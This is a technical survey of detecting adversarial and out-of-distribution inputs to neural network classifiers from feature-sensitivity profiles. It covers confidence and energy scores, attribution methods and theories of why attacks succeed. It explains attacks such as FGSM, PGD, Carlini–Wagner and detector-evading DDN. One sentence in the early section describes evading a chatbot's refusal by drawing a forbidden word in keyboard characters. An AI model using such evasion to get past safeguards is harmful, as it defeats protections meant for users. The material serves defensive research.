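# Detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs from changes in a neural network's feature sensitivities

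## The detection problem and how feature sensitivity is measured

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and returns a score for each class it was trained to recognise. It does this for any input of the right shape, even an unsuitable one, so a network trained only on cats and dogs will classify a lorry as one or the other. Detectors run beside the classifier and try to flag such inputs before anyone acts on the answer. The best-known detectors flag inputs for which the scores suggest low confidence. Another family measures how much the answer depended on different pixels, neurons or other internal quantities. Researchers hope that an unusual pattern of dependence will reveal an abnormal input even when the scores look ordinary.

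The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by the stage of a system's life at which they act. Detection of adversarial inputs belongs to the last stage, inference, when the network is finished and the defender controls only its inputs. A detector takes a query, and optionally the trained network, and labels the query adversarial or benign. It does not make the network itself more robust. Methods that measure feature sensitivity always need the network, and many need its internals or gradients as well as its outputs.

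### Abnormal inputs, singly and in bulk

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that the network gets it wrong. The term dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a test image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily, and that the same altered images often fooled other networks with different architectures or training data. The usual formal definition, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), starts from a natural input $x$ that the network classifies correctly. An adversarial example is a second input $\tilde{x}$ that the network classifies incorrectly, although the distance $\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert$ is very small.

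Making one can be cheap. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss that training minimised, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $y$ the correct label. Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, these steps change the output by $\epsilon m n$. With enough pixels, the output can therefore change a lot even when the change to each pixel is too small to see.

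Research on images usually assumes that adversarial changes are small, but this assumption does not always hold for other kinds of input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets no size limit in its glossary and counts any modified test sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. It describes a review of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the system had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without solving an optimisation problem. Text has no obvious measure of a small change, and an attacker can get past a chatbot's refusal by drawing a forbidden word in keyboard characters instead of typing it.

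An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, and can arise without anyone intending it. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish two causes. Under semantic shift, the relation between inputs and labels, $p(y \mid x)$, differs from training. They test this by giving handwritten digits and COVID images to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, $p(x)$, differs, and they test this with corrupted or restyled versions of ImageNet pictures. The two shifts call for different responses because a network with no class for digits cannot label a handwritten digit correctly, but it may well label a blurred dog correctly.

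"Shift" can also describe a change in a whole stream of data. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compare the source distribution $p$ of the training data with the target distribution $q$ of the inputs after deployment, testing the null hypothesis $p(x) = q(x)$. They note that with a single new input, the problem reduces to anomaly detection, which means deciding whether that point is unusual, while with a batch it becomes a two-sample test of whether two sets of points could have come from the same distribution.

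Testing single inputs and testing whole batches detect different problems. Suppose a digit classifier that saw all ten digits equally often in training starts to receive mostly sevens. Each seven is normal, so a detector for single inputs has no reason to flag it, but the batch has changed. Rabanser and colleagues' framework includes this case as label shift, in which the class proportions change but the appearance of each class stays the same. Conversely, one adversarial image among ten thousand barely changes any statistic of the batch. A positive batch test also doesn't show which inputs caused the result or whether the change matters. Rabanser and colleagues point out that distributions shift all the time and that many shifts barely affect accuracy.

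An *adversarial distribution shift* is a change in the incoming data caused by someone who wants the network to fail. A batch test compresses each input to a few numbers before comparing distributions, so an opponent can in principle change the inputs without changing those numbers. Rabanser and colleagues say that such cases are trivial to construct but expect them to be very rare without an opponent, and they do not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

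### Confidence scores

The cheapest detectors use only the output. A classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ real numbers called logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the largest of these probabilities, $\max_y p(y \mid x)$, as a score and flagged inputs where it was low. This *maximum softmax probability* remains the standard baseline. A close relative is the entropy of the whole distribution,

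$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x),$$

which is zero when one class holds all the probability and $\log K$ when the classes share it equally, so a high value marks an unsure network. The two rarely disagree by much. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax output from the uniform distribution, which is just $\log K - H(x)$, and its detection results tracked those of the maximum probability closely.

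Softmax discards something, however. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they carry no trace of how large the logits were overall. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information, the *energy*:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

$T$ is a temperature, usually 1. Training lowers the energy of the training data, so a high energy suggests an OOD input. At $T = 1$ the two scores are related by $\log \max_y p(y \mid x) = E(x) + \max_y f_y(x)$. Inputs from the training distribution tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit, which partly cancel in the sum. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two images given to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An image from CIFAR-10 had a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an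 energy of −11.19, while an image from a set of house numbers had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. By the identity, energy is nearly equal to minus the largest logit whenever confidence is near 1, so the energies differed because the largest logit was about 11 for the CIFAR-10 image and about 7 for the house number.

All three scores are free in practice. They need the one forward pass that classification needs anyway.

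### Grading a detector

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a chosen threshold. Abnormal inputs count as positives, so the *true-positive rate* is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both rates, and the receiver operating characteristic curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes.

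The area under that curve, *AUROC*, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC stays the same if we swap which class counts as positive and reverse the sign of the score.

An operator has to choose one threshold, though, so the useful figure is the *true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate*, which is the share of abnormal inputs caught when a fixed share of normal inputs, say 5%, may trigger an alarm. OOD papers usually convey the same information with *FPR95*, the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95%. Liu and colleagues, like most of that literature, treat normal inputs as the positive class, so the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts.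 Lower is better. An FPR95 of 33% means that the detector catches 67% of OOD inputs while raising false alarms on 5% of normal ones. If a paper treats abnormal inputs as the positive class, FPR95 is instead the share of normal inputs that trigger false alarms when the detector catches 95% of abnormal ones.

A detector's FPR95 can improve with little or no improvement in its AUROC. Liu and colleagues replaced maximum softmax probability with energy for a CIFAR-10 network, and average FPR95 over six OOD test sets fell from 51% to 33%, while average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92. On the house-number images alone, FPR95 improved from 48% to 36%, but AUROC got slightly worse. AUROC gives equal weight to all parts of the ROC curve, including those where no one would set a threshold.

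Neither number reflects how rare abnormal inputs are. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of them at a 5% false-positive rate raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Their network for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, misclassified 1.69% of test images. Maximum softmax probability separated those errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.97 but an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.48.

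### When the wrong answer is a confident one

A confidence score can only separate inputs that differ in confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to an MNIST classifier and got an average confidence of 91%. Real digits scored higher still, so confidence detected the noise with an AUROC of 0.90. But detection depended on a narrow gap between noise and digits, and a score of 91% could not be interpreted on its own.

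An attacker can make a network misclassify inputs with high confidence. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on pixel values between 0 and 1, the fast gradient sign method made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the error rate was 87% and the average probability given to the wrong labels was 96.6%. If the network's confidence on ordinary inputs falls in the same range, any confidence threshold strict enough to catch the attack also rejects a large share of ordinary inputs.

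The method did not even aim at high confidence, but later attacks do. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which detects adversarial images from attributions, describes an attack by Carlini and Wagner that penalises the optimiser until the wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's by at least an adjustable constant. Raising the constant produces more confident errors. Such attacks can in principle fool the energy score too, because energy is never higher than minus the largest logit, so an attacker can bring it down into the normal range by raising the wrong logit. The phishing review has the same weakness, because analysts saw only the pages about which the system was uncertain and would never have seen an attack that made it certain.

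### Measuring what an answer depends on

Dependence has several conflicting definitions. In all of them, $F(x)$ is one output number, usually the logit or probability of the predicted class, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the *features*. The features may be pixels or internal quantities such as neurons, channels or attention heads. When they are internal, $F$ stands for the part of the network above them. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), for example, attributes class scores to the feature maps inside image networks. A feature's value on an input is its *activation*. An *attribution* is a number for how much one feature contributed to the output on that input, and the input's *sensitivity profile* is the vector of attributions for all the chosen features.

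The simplest measure is the gradient, $\partial F / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains that one forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every feature. Gradient methods are popular mainly because they need so little computation. Their weakness is that the gradient describes the network's behaviour only very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero even though the output depends on this feature alone.

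*Gradient times activation*, $x_i \cdot \partial F / \partial x_i$, takes the same two passes. It treats the network as a linear function around the input and reads off each term of the sum, as *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) makes explicit. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says the multiplication eases the flatness problem. It may do so where the gradient is small, but where the gradient is exactly zero, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example, the product is zero too.

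*Leave-one-out* masking avoids gradients. It replaces feature $i$ by a reference value, usually 0, runs the network again, and records the drop in the output:

$$\phi_i(x) = F(x) - F(x_{(i)})$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the input with feature $i$ masked. The result is an actual change in the output, which is more than one can claim for most gradient methods, and it requires no access to the network's insides. The price is one forward pass per feature plus one for the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, hence 3,072 values, and masking each of them takes 3,073 passes. Ancona and colleagues cite a perturbation method that needed up to hours for a single image. Those passes do yield a by-product: they also show how masking each pixel changes every hidden neuron, and Yang and colleagues use this to get attributions for intermediate layers with no further queries. Masking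 features one at a time has a blind spot, however. If two features each suffice for the answer, removing either changes nothing, and both get zero.

*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves the whole input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to $x$ and averages the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

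*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the baseline $x'$ as an uninformative input, such as a black image, that the network scores near zero. The attributions add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In the flat example, the path crosses the slope between 0 and 1, so the feature receives its full attribution of 1.

A computer approximates the integral by a sum, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300 steps. *Visual-TCAV* compared these extremes on three image networks and found that 20 steps ranked its attributions almost exactly as 300 did, with rank correlations above 0.998. The running time for one concept and class on the slowest network fell from nearly 24 minutes to about three and a half. Language models seem to need more steps. In *Self-Critique and Refinement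 for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the approximation error levelled off at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, and the experiments used 1,000 for Qwen. That is a lot of computation for each query to a deployed system. Completeness can be used to check whether there were enough steps, since any gap between the sum of the attributions and $F(x) - F(x')$ is numerical error.

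*Shapley values* come from cooperative game theory. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one after another in some order, and credit each with the change in output at its turn. The Shapley value is the average credit over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ F\big(x_{\pi, \le i}\big) - F\big(x_{\pi, < i}\big) \Big]$$

Here $x_{\pi, < i}$ has actual values for the features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$ and baseline values for the rest, and $x_{\pi, \le i}$ also has the actual value for feature $i$. Different orders share many of these mixed inputs, but there are still $2^n$ distinct ones, so exact computation is impractical for more than about two dozen features. Sampling a few orders reduces the computation, but each order still takes about $n$ forward passes, or 10,000 for an image of 100 × 100 pixels.

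Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that the mixed inputs used to compute Shapley values may look like nothing in the training data, and that the network's behaviour on them may produce artefacts. The same worry applies to leave-one-out and, to a lesser degree, to the half-faded images along an integrated-gradients path. This matters for OOD detection because the measurement itself can feed the network OOD inputs.

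Ancona and colleagues show that the methods are closely related. Leave-one-out with a zero reference equals the feature's value times the average gradient as that feature alone goes from zero to its actual value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient as all the features move together, and gradient times activation uses only the gradient at the actual values. These differences matter even for the minimum of two numbers, a function Sundararajan and colleagues use to contrast their method with Shapley values. The last column below extends their comparison to the other measures, with a baseline of zero.

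| Measure | Value for feature $i$ | Passes per input | Result for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\partial F / \partial x_i$ | 1 forward, 1 backward | (1, 0) |
| Gradient × activation | $x_i \, \partial F / \partial x_i$ | 1 forward, 1 backward | (1, 0) |
| Leave-one-out | $F(x) - F(x_{(i)})$ | $n + 1$ forward | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | $(x_i - x'_i)$ × mean gradient on the path | 1 forward and 1 backward per step; 20 to 1,000 steps | (1, 0) |
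| Shapley values | mean change over all orders | $2^n$ forward exactly; about $n$ per sampled order | (½, ½) |

When a function returns the minimum of two numbers and its output is 1, leave-one-out assigns each number a score of 1, for a total of 2, because setting either number to zero brings the minimum to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues think it somewhat subjective whether to prefer scores of (1, 0) or (½, ½). The choice matters a good deal when explaining a decision to a person, but a detector's profile doesn't have to explain the decision correctly as long as it is consistent on normal inputs and different on abnormal ones.

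### One example, worked through

Suppose the last layer of a two-class network weighs three features by 2, 1 and 3. If the second class's logit is fixed at zero, the first class's logit is the margin $z = 2h_1 + h_2 + 3h_3$, and the confidence in the first class is $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. A normal input produces activations (2, 1, 0). An altered version of that input, or a different kind of input, produces (0.5, 1, 1).

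| | Normal input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (2, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 1) |
| Contributions (weight × activation) | (4, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 3) |
| Margin | 5 | 5 |
| Confidence | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Entropy | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Energy | −5.007 | −5.007 |
| Share of each feature | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| Gradient of the margin | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 3) |

All the confidence scores, including energy, are identical for the two inputs, so a detector that reads only the output cannot tell them apart. The inputs can still be distinguished by how much each feature contributes to the decision. The first feature accounts for 80% of the decision on the normal input but only 20% on the altered one, where a feature that previously contributed nothing accounts for 60%. The total variation distance between the two sets of shares, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.6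 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A profile has a size and a pattern, and here only the pattern changed, since the contributions add up to 5 for both inputs. The result is different when leave-one-out is applied to the probability instead of the margin. The drops are then (0.262, 0.011, 0) for the normal input and (0.011, 0.011, 0.113) for the altered one, so the altered input's total is about half the normal input's, and the distance between the shares grows to 0.88. Because the softmax function is curved, removing one dominant feature lowers the probability far more than its share of the margin suggests.

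The activations also differ between the two inputs, so a detector could read them directly. Karmacharya and colleagues do roughly this. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active latents out of many, and compare an input's latents with the average for its predicted class. Their score does not depend on whether the classifier used those latents in its decision. This makes little difference in the example, because the contributions are just the activations multiplied by fixed weights. But if the example had a fourth feature with weight zero, its activation could jump from 0 to 9 without affecting the decision. An activation detector would register a large change, while a sensitivity detector would register none. The reverse can happen when features interact. If the output were the product $h_1 h_2$, the gradient with respect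 to $h_1$ would be $h_2$, so doubling $h_2$ would double the network's sensitivity to the first feature without changing that feature's activation.

As the last row of the table shows, a detector that used the raw gradient at this layer could not tell the two inputs apart, because the gradient of a linear layer is its weights, which are the same for every input. Gradient times activation, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline all give (4, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 3) for the margin. Using the gradient of the probability instead would not help, because it only multiplies the weights by $p(1 - p)$, which depends only on the model's confidence and is about 0.0066 for both inputs. Whether the altered input is detectable from its sensitivities therefore depends on the measure and on the layer. In earlier layers, the gradient passes through ReLUs that are on for some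 inputs and off for others, so even the raw gradient can differ between inputs.

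## Why abnormal inputs might change which features dominate

In the worked example, the altered input was assumed to draw most of its margin from a feature that contributed nothing on the normal input. Whether real adversarial examples behave this way depends on why attacks succeed, which researchers have not settled. Under some explanations the whole sensitivity profile grows but keeps its pattern, and under others the pattern changes. Under one well-supported explanation, an attacked input can have much the same profile as a normal one.

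### Nearness to the decision boundary

Many attacks look for the smallest change that works, so they stop just after the network's answer flips. Take a two-class network with margin $z$ and probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ for the first class. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25 on the decision boundary, where $z = 0$, and falls towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. It is 0.0066 at a margin of 5 and 0.235 at a margin of 0.5. If the margin's gradient is the same at both points, the probability is about 35 times more sensitive at the smaller margin. An attack that ends just across the boundary should therefore produce an input where the probability has an unusually large gradient.

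Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, built a detector on this argument. They define *input sensitivity* as the length of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, taking the network's own prediction $\hat{y}$ as the correct label:

$$S(x, \hat{y}) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x, \hat{y})}{\partial x} \right\rVert_2$$

With two classes, this loss is $-\log p$, so the factor is $1-p$ instead of $p(1-p)$, and the ratio between the two margins rises to about 56. With more classes, the gradient is the sum of $p_j \nabla (f_j - f_{\hat{y}})$ over every class $j$ other than the predicted one, where the $f_j$ are the logits. Each term is weighted by its class's probability, so the sum shrinks as the predicted class's probability approaches 1.

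Li and colleagues trained a second neural network to distinguish the gradient maps of clean images from those of attacked ones. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 20-class subset of ImageNet, against attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. Three of the five attacks (DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN) minimise the $L_2$ distance, the Euclidean length of the change. The other two, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), limit the $L_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any one pixel value. PGD repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. For comparison, a third network received only the pixels. The table gives AUROC.

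| Attack | Gradient map, CIFAR-10 | Gradient map, ImageNet subset | Pixels only, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Carlini–Wagner, any wrong class | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| DDN, any wrong class | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| PGD, any wrong class | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| PGD, chosen wrong class | 0.64 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

These results fit the boundary argument well. PGD keeps changing an image after the label flips, up to a fixed limit, so its images end up far from the boundary. Li and colleagues found no clear separation between the gradient lengths of PGD images and those of clean images. To address this, they combined the gradient and pixel detectors, using whichever was more certain, and the combination scored at least 0.98 on every attack.

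But the attacker can choose where an attack stops. For example, raising the confidence constant in the Carlini–Wagner attack moves the image away from the boundary. Li and colleagues also had the targeted version of DDN optimise against the detector as well as the classifier. It succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, and the $L_2$ size of its changes rose only from 0.45 to 0.618.

### Size, pattern and confidence

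None of the detectors in that comparison used softmax confidence as its score, although it is the obvious alternative. A two-class network has low confidence on every input near its decision boundary, so this easily computed score should flag the same inputs.

Adding a third input to the two from the worked example makes the overlap exact. Here, the gradient is the derivative of the probability with respect to the three activations.

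| | Normal input | Input near the boundary | Altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | (2, 1, 0) | (0.2, 0.1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 1) |
| Margin | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Confidence | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.993 |
| Length of gradient | 0.025 | 0.879 | 0.025 |
| Share of each feature | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |

At this layer, gradient length depends only on $p(1-p)$, which falls steadily as confidence rises. Gradient length and maximum softmax probability therefore rank inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC on any test set. Both flag the input near the boundary but miss the altered one.

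The shares behave differently. Dividing each gradient by the total removes the factor:

$$\frac{\lvert \partial p / \partial x_i \rvert}{\sum_j \lvert \partial p / \partial x_j \rvert} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\lvert \partial z / \partial x_i \rvert}{p(1-p)\sum_j \lvert \partial z / \partial x_j \rvert} = \frac{\lvert \partial z / \partial x_i \rvert}{\sum_j \lvert \partial z / \partial x_j \rvert}$$

The same cancellation works for gradient times activation. So a change in size that comes only from $p(1-p)$ adds no information beyond the confidence, while a change in pattern can. The boundary argument predicts a change in size but, with two classes, gives no reason to expect a change in pattern.

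This distinction is less clear in real networks. In earlier layers, the length of the margin's gradient varies between inputs, so the size of the profile can contain information that the confidence doesn't. With many classes, the runner-up dominates the loss gradient near a boundary, and the pattern shifts towards the features that separate the top two classes. The runner-up is also visible in the softmax output, and taking the gradient of a single logit avoids the effect. Li and colleagues' detector received the whole gradient map, so it may have used pattern as well as size. Its AUROC of 0.86 against PGD, where gradient lengths did not clearly separate adversarial from normal inputs, is some evidence that it did, but without a confidence baseline it's hard to say how much of its success came from new information.

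### Attacks through sensitive neurons

If a few neurons have an outsized influence on the answer, an attack might work by pushing those, and their contributions would then stand out. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, define the sensitivity of neuron $i$ on input $x$ as the smallest change $\Delta$ to that neuron's output that makes the network change its answer, so a *low* $\Delta$ means a sensitive neuron. For the neurons that feed the logits, it has a simple form:

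$$\Delta(i, x) = \frac{f_y(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x)}{W_{i,\hat{y}} - W_{i,y}}$$

Here $y$ is the input's class, $\hat{y}$ is the class that would replace it, and $W$ is the last layer's weights. The numerator is the margin. In the worked example, with weights of 2, 1 and 3 and a margin of 5, the three neurons would have to fall by 2.5, 5 and 1.67 respectively for any one of them alone to change the class. These values are the same for the normal and the altered input, and at a margin of 0.5 they are all a tenth as large. At the last layer of a two-class network, this measure is equivalent to applying the boundary argument to one neuron at a time.

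Suri and Evans used it to build attacks. They chose one neuron and searched for an image whose output matched what the network would produce if that neuron's value changed by $\Delta$. On a CIFAR-10 network, targeting the most sensitive neuron succeeded on 34.1% of images, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range. Trying the top 16 neurons one after another succeeded on 99.9%, the same as ordinary PGD. On an ImageNet network, targeting a single neuron succeeded on 98.1% of images, with changes of up to 4/255. These results show less about mechanism than they seem to, because the search constrains the network's output but not its other neurons, so a successful attack on one neuron may also have changed hundreds of others.

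Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured how far neurons do move. For a neuron $F^m$ (one channel of a convolutional layer), they average the change between each clean image $x_i$ and its attacked version $x_i'$:

$$\sigma(F^m) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\dim F^m(x_i)} \big\lVert F^m(x_i) - F^m(x_i') \big\rVert_1$$

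Despite its name, $\sigma$ measures a change in a neuron's activation, not in its sensitivity. Computing it requires both the clean and the attacked image, but a detector never has the clean one. The detector must instead compare the attacked image with normal images, so a change in activation is useful for detection when it takes the neuron outside its usual range, which a large $\sigma$ does not guarantee.

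In a standard CIFAR-10 network, PGD with a budget of 2/255 changed activations by 72% of their clean size at the tenth convolutional layer and by 148% at the thirteenth. In a network trained on attacked images, the changes were 12% and 23%. But two unrelated photographs also produce very different activations, so we can't infer a detection rate from these percentages.

Zhang and colleagues found a link between movement and influence that is more useful for detection. They computed each last-layer neuron's contribution to the wrong class as its activation times its weight, which equals gradient times activation and requires only the attacked image. The neurons that moved most tended to contribute most, with an average rank correlation of 0.428 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A contribution profile would therefore capture some of the movement but miss much of it. Attacks aimed at ten different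 classes disturbed mostly the same neurons in early layers but different ones in late layers, so a detector that uses late layers probably needs a separate normal profile for each class.

Both groups then interfered with the sensitive neurons, and their results are evidence against a special set of neurons that only attacks use. When Suri and Evans removed the most sensitive 20%, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3, but removing nearly half the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. When Zhang and colleagues scaled the outputs of their most sensitive 10% down to about 70% of normal, the classifier's accuracy on clean images collapsed. Doing the same to insensitive neurons did little harm. The classifier relies heavily on sensitive neurons for ordinary inputs, so strong contributions from them don't indicate an attack. An attack visibly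 changes the sensitivity profile only if it pushes these neurons to unusual values or into unusual combinations. If it gives them the values that a genuine member of the wrong class would produce, the profile will look normal for that class.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks do something close to this. They use "feature" for any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one, so a neuron's activation qualifies and so does a faint texture that no single neuron tracks. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robustly useful* if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

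$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes. A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails the second condition. Networks learn both kinds of feature because ordinary training rewards any predictive feature, whether or not people can see it. An attacker can then reverse the non-robust ones with changes that people barely notice.

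To test this, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class at random for each training image, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. The resulting images look mislabelled to a person, yet a new network trained on them did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. They still got 33.4% in a harder version, where every new label is the next class in the list, so a network that learned from the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. The alterations must have added something that also predicts the class in natural images.

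This can make attacks hard for a sensitivity detector to catch. Suppose that on clean cat pictures the network draws a share $r$ of its "cat" score from robust features such as ears, and the rest from non-robust ones. A dog picture altered to be classified as a cat has no cat's ears, so its whole "cat" score comes from non-robust features. If these keep their usual proportions among themselves, the total variation distance between the two sets of shares is exactly $r$. The change should be easy to see if $r = 0.4$, but could be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between cats if $r = 0.1$. So the more a network relies on non-robust features for clean images, the less an attack changes its profile. Even a large $r$ helps only if the measured neurons keep the two kinds of feature apart, and Crawford and colleagues cite evidence that networks build robust features out of non-robust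 ones.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, asking whether a network could learn good representations from them alone. The answer, as summarised in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), is that under self-supervised learning, where training uses no labels, these features transfer much worse than robust ones, so they may be closer to a backdoor in supervised training than to general knowledge about images. This is a reasonable objection to calling them real features, but it matters little for detection, because the classifiers in question mostly learned from labels and the detector's problem arises as long as those classifiers use non-robust features on clean inputs.

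More importantly, some attacks use no such features, as Ilyas and colleagues allow. Crawford and colleagues call these attacks *adversarial bugs*, which exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. To estimate how common these bugs are, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and measure how far the attack moves the copies' average output. They divide this distance by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the copies also assign the image to a different class, which suggests that the attack changed features of the data. A value near 0 suggests a bug. The measure assumes that networks with different random starts learn similar features, which Crawford and colleagues expect to be false for some architectures and datasets.

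On a standard CIFAR-10 network attacked with PGD, 64.3% of successful attacks had a value below 0.10 at a budget of 1/255. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So weak attacks mostly exploit bugs, while almost all attacks at 8/255, the budget that Suri and Evans used on CIFAR-10, manipulate features that other networks share.

In example plots, the loss forms a sharp, narrow dip around a bug, while around a feature-using attack it curves about as gently as it does around a natural image. Crawford and colleagues also built attacks specifically to avoid fooling the copies, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The network returned to the original class on 85.7% of these images, compared with 4.5% for ordinary PGD attacks. They did not build a detector, but their results suggest that one based on local steepness or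 instability would work best on bugs and have little signal to use at larger budgets.

### Interference between features

Recent work offers a mechanism that does predict a change of pattern. A network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles, an arrangement called *superposition*. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the layer's activations as a sum of feature directions $v_i$ with strengths $a_i$. Reading off feature $j$, for unit-length directions, gives

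$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. Natural inputs activate few features at once, so this interference stays small. Suppose 40 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05. A natural image that activates two of them at strength 0.5 adds 0.05 to the reading for feature $j$. An attack that activates all 40 at the same strength adds 1, so feature $j$ appears to be present when it isn't. If this explanation is right, attacked inputs should show many weak contributions instead of the few strong ones seen in normal inputs.

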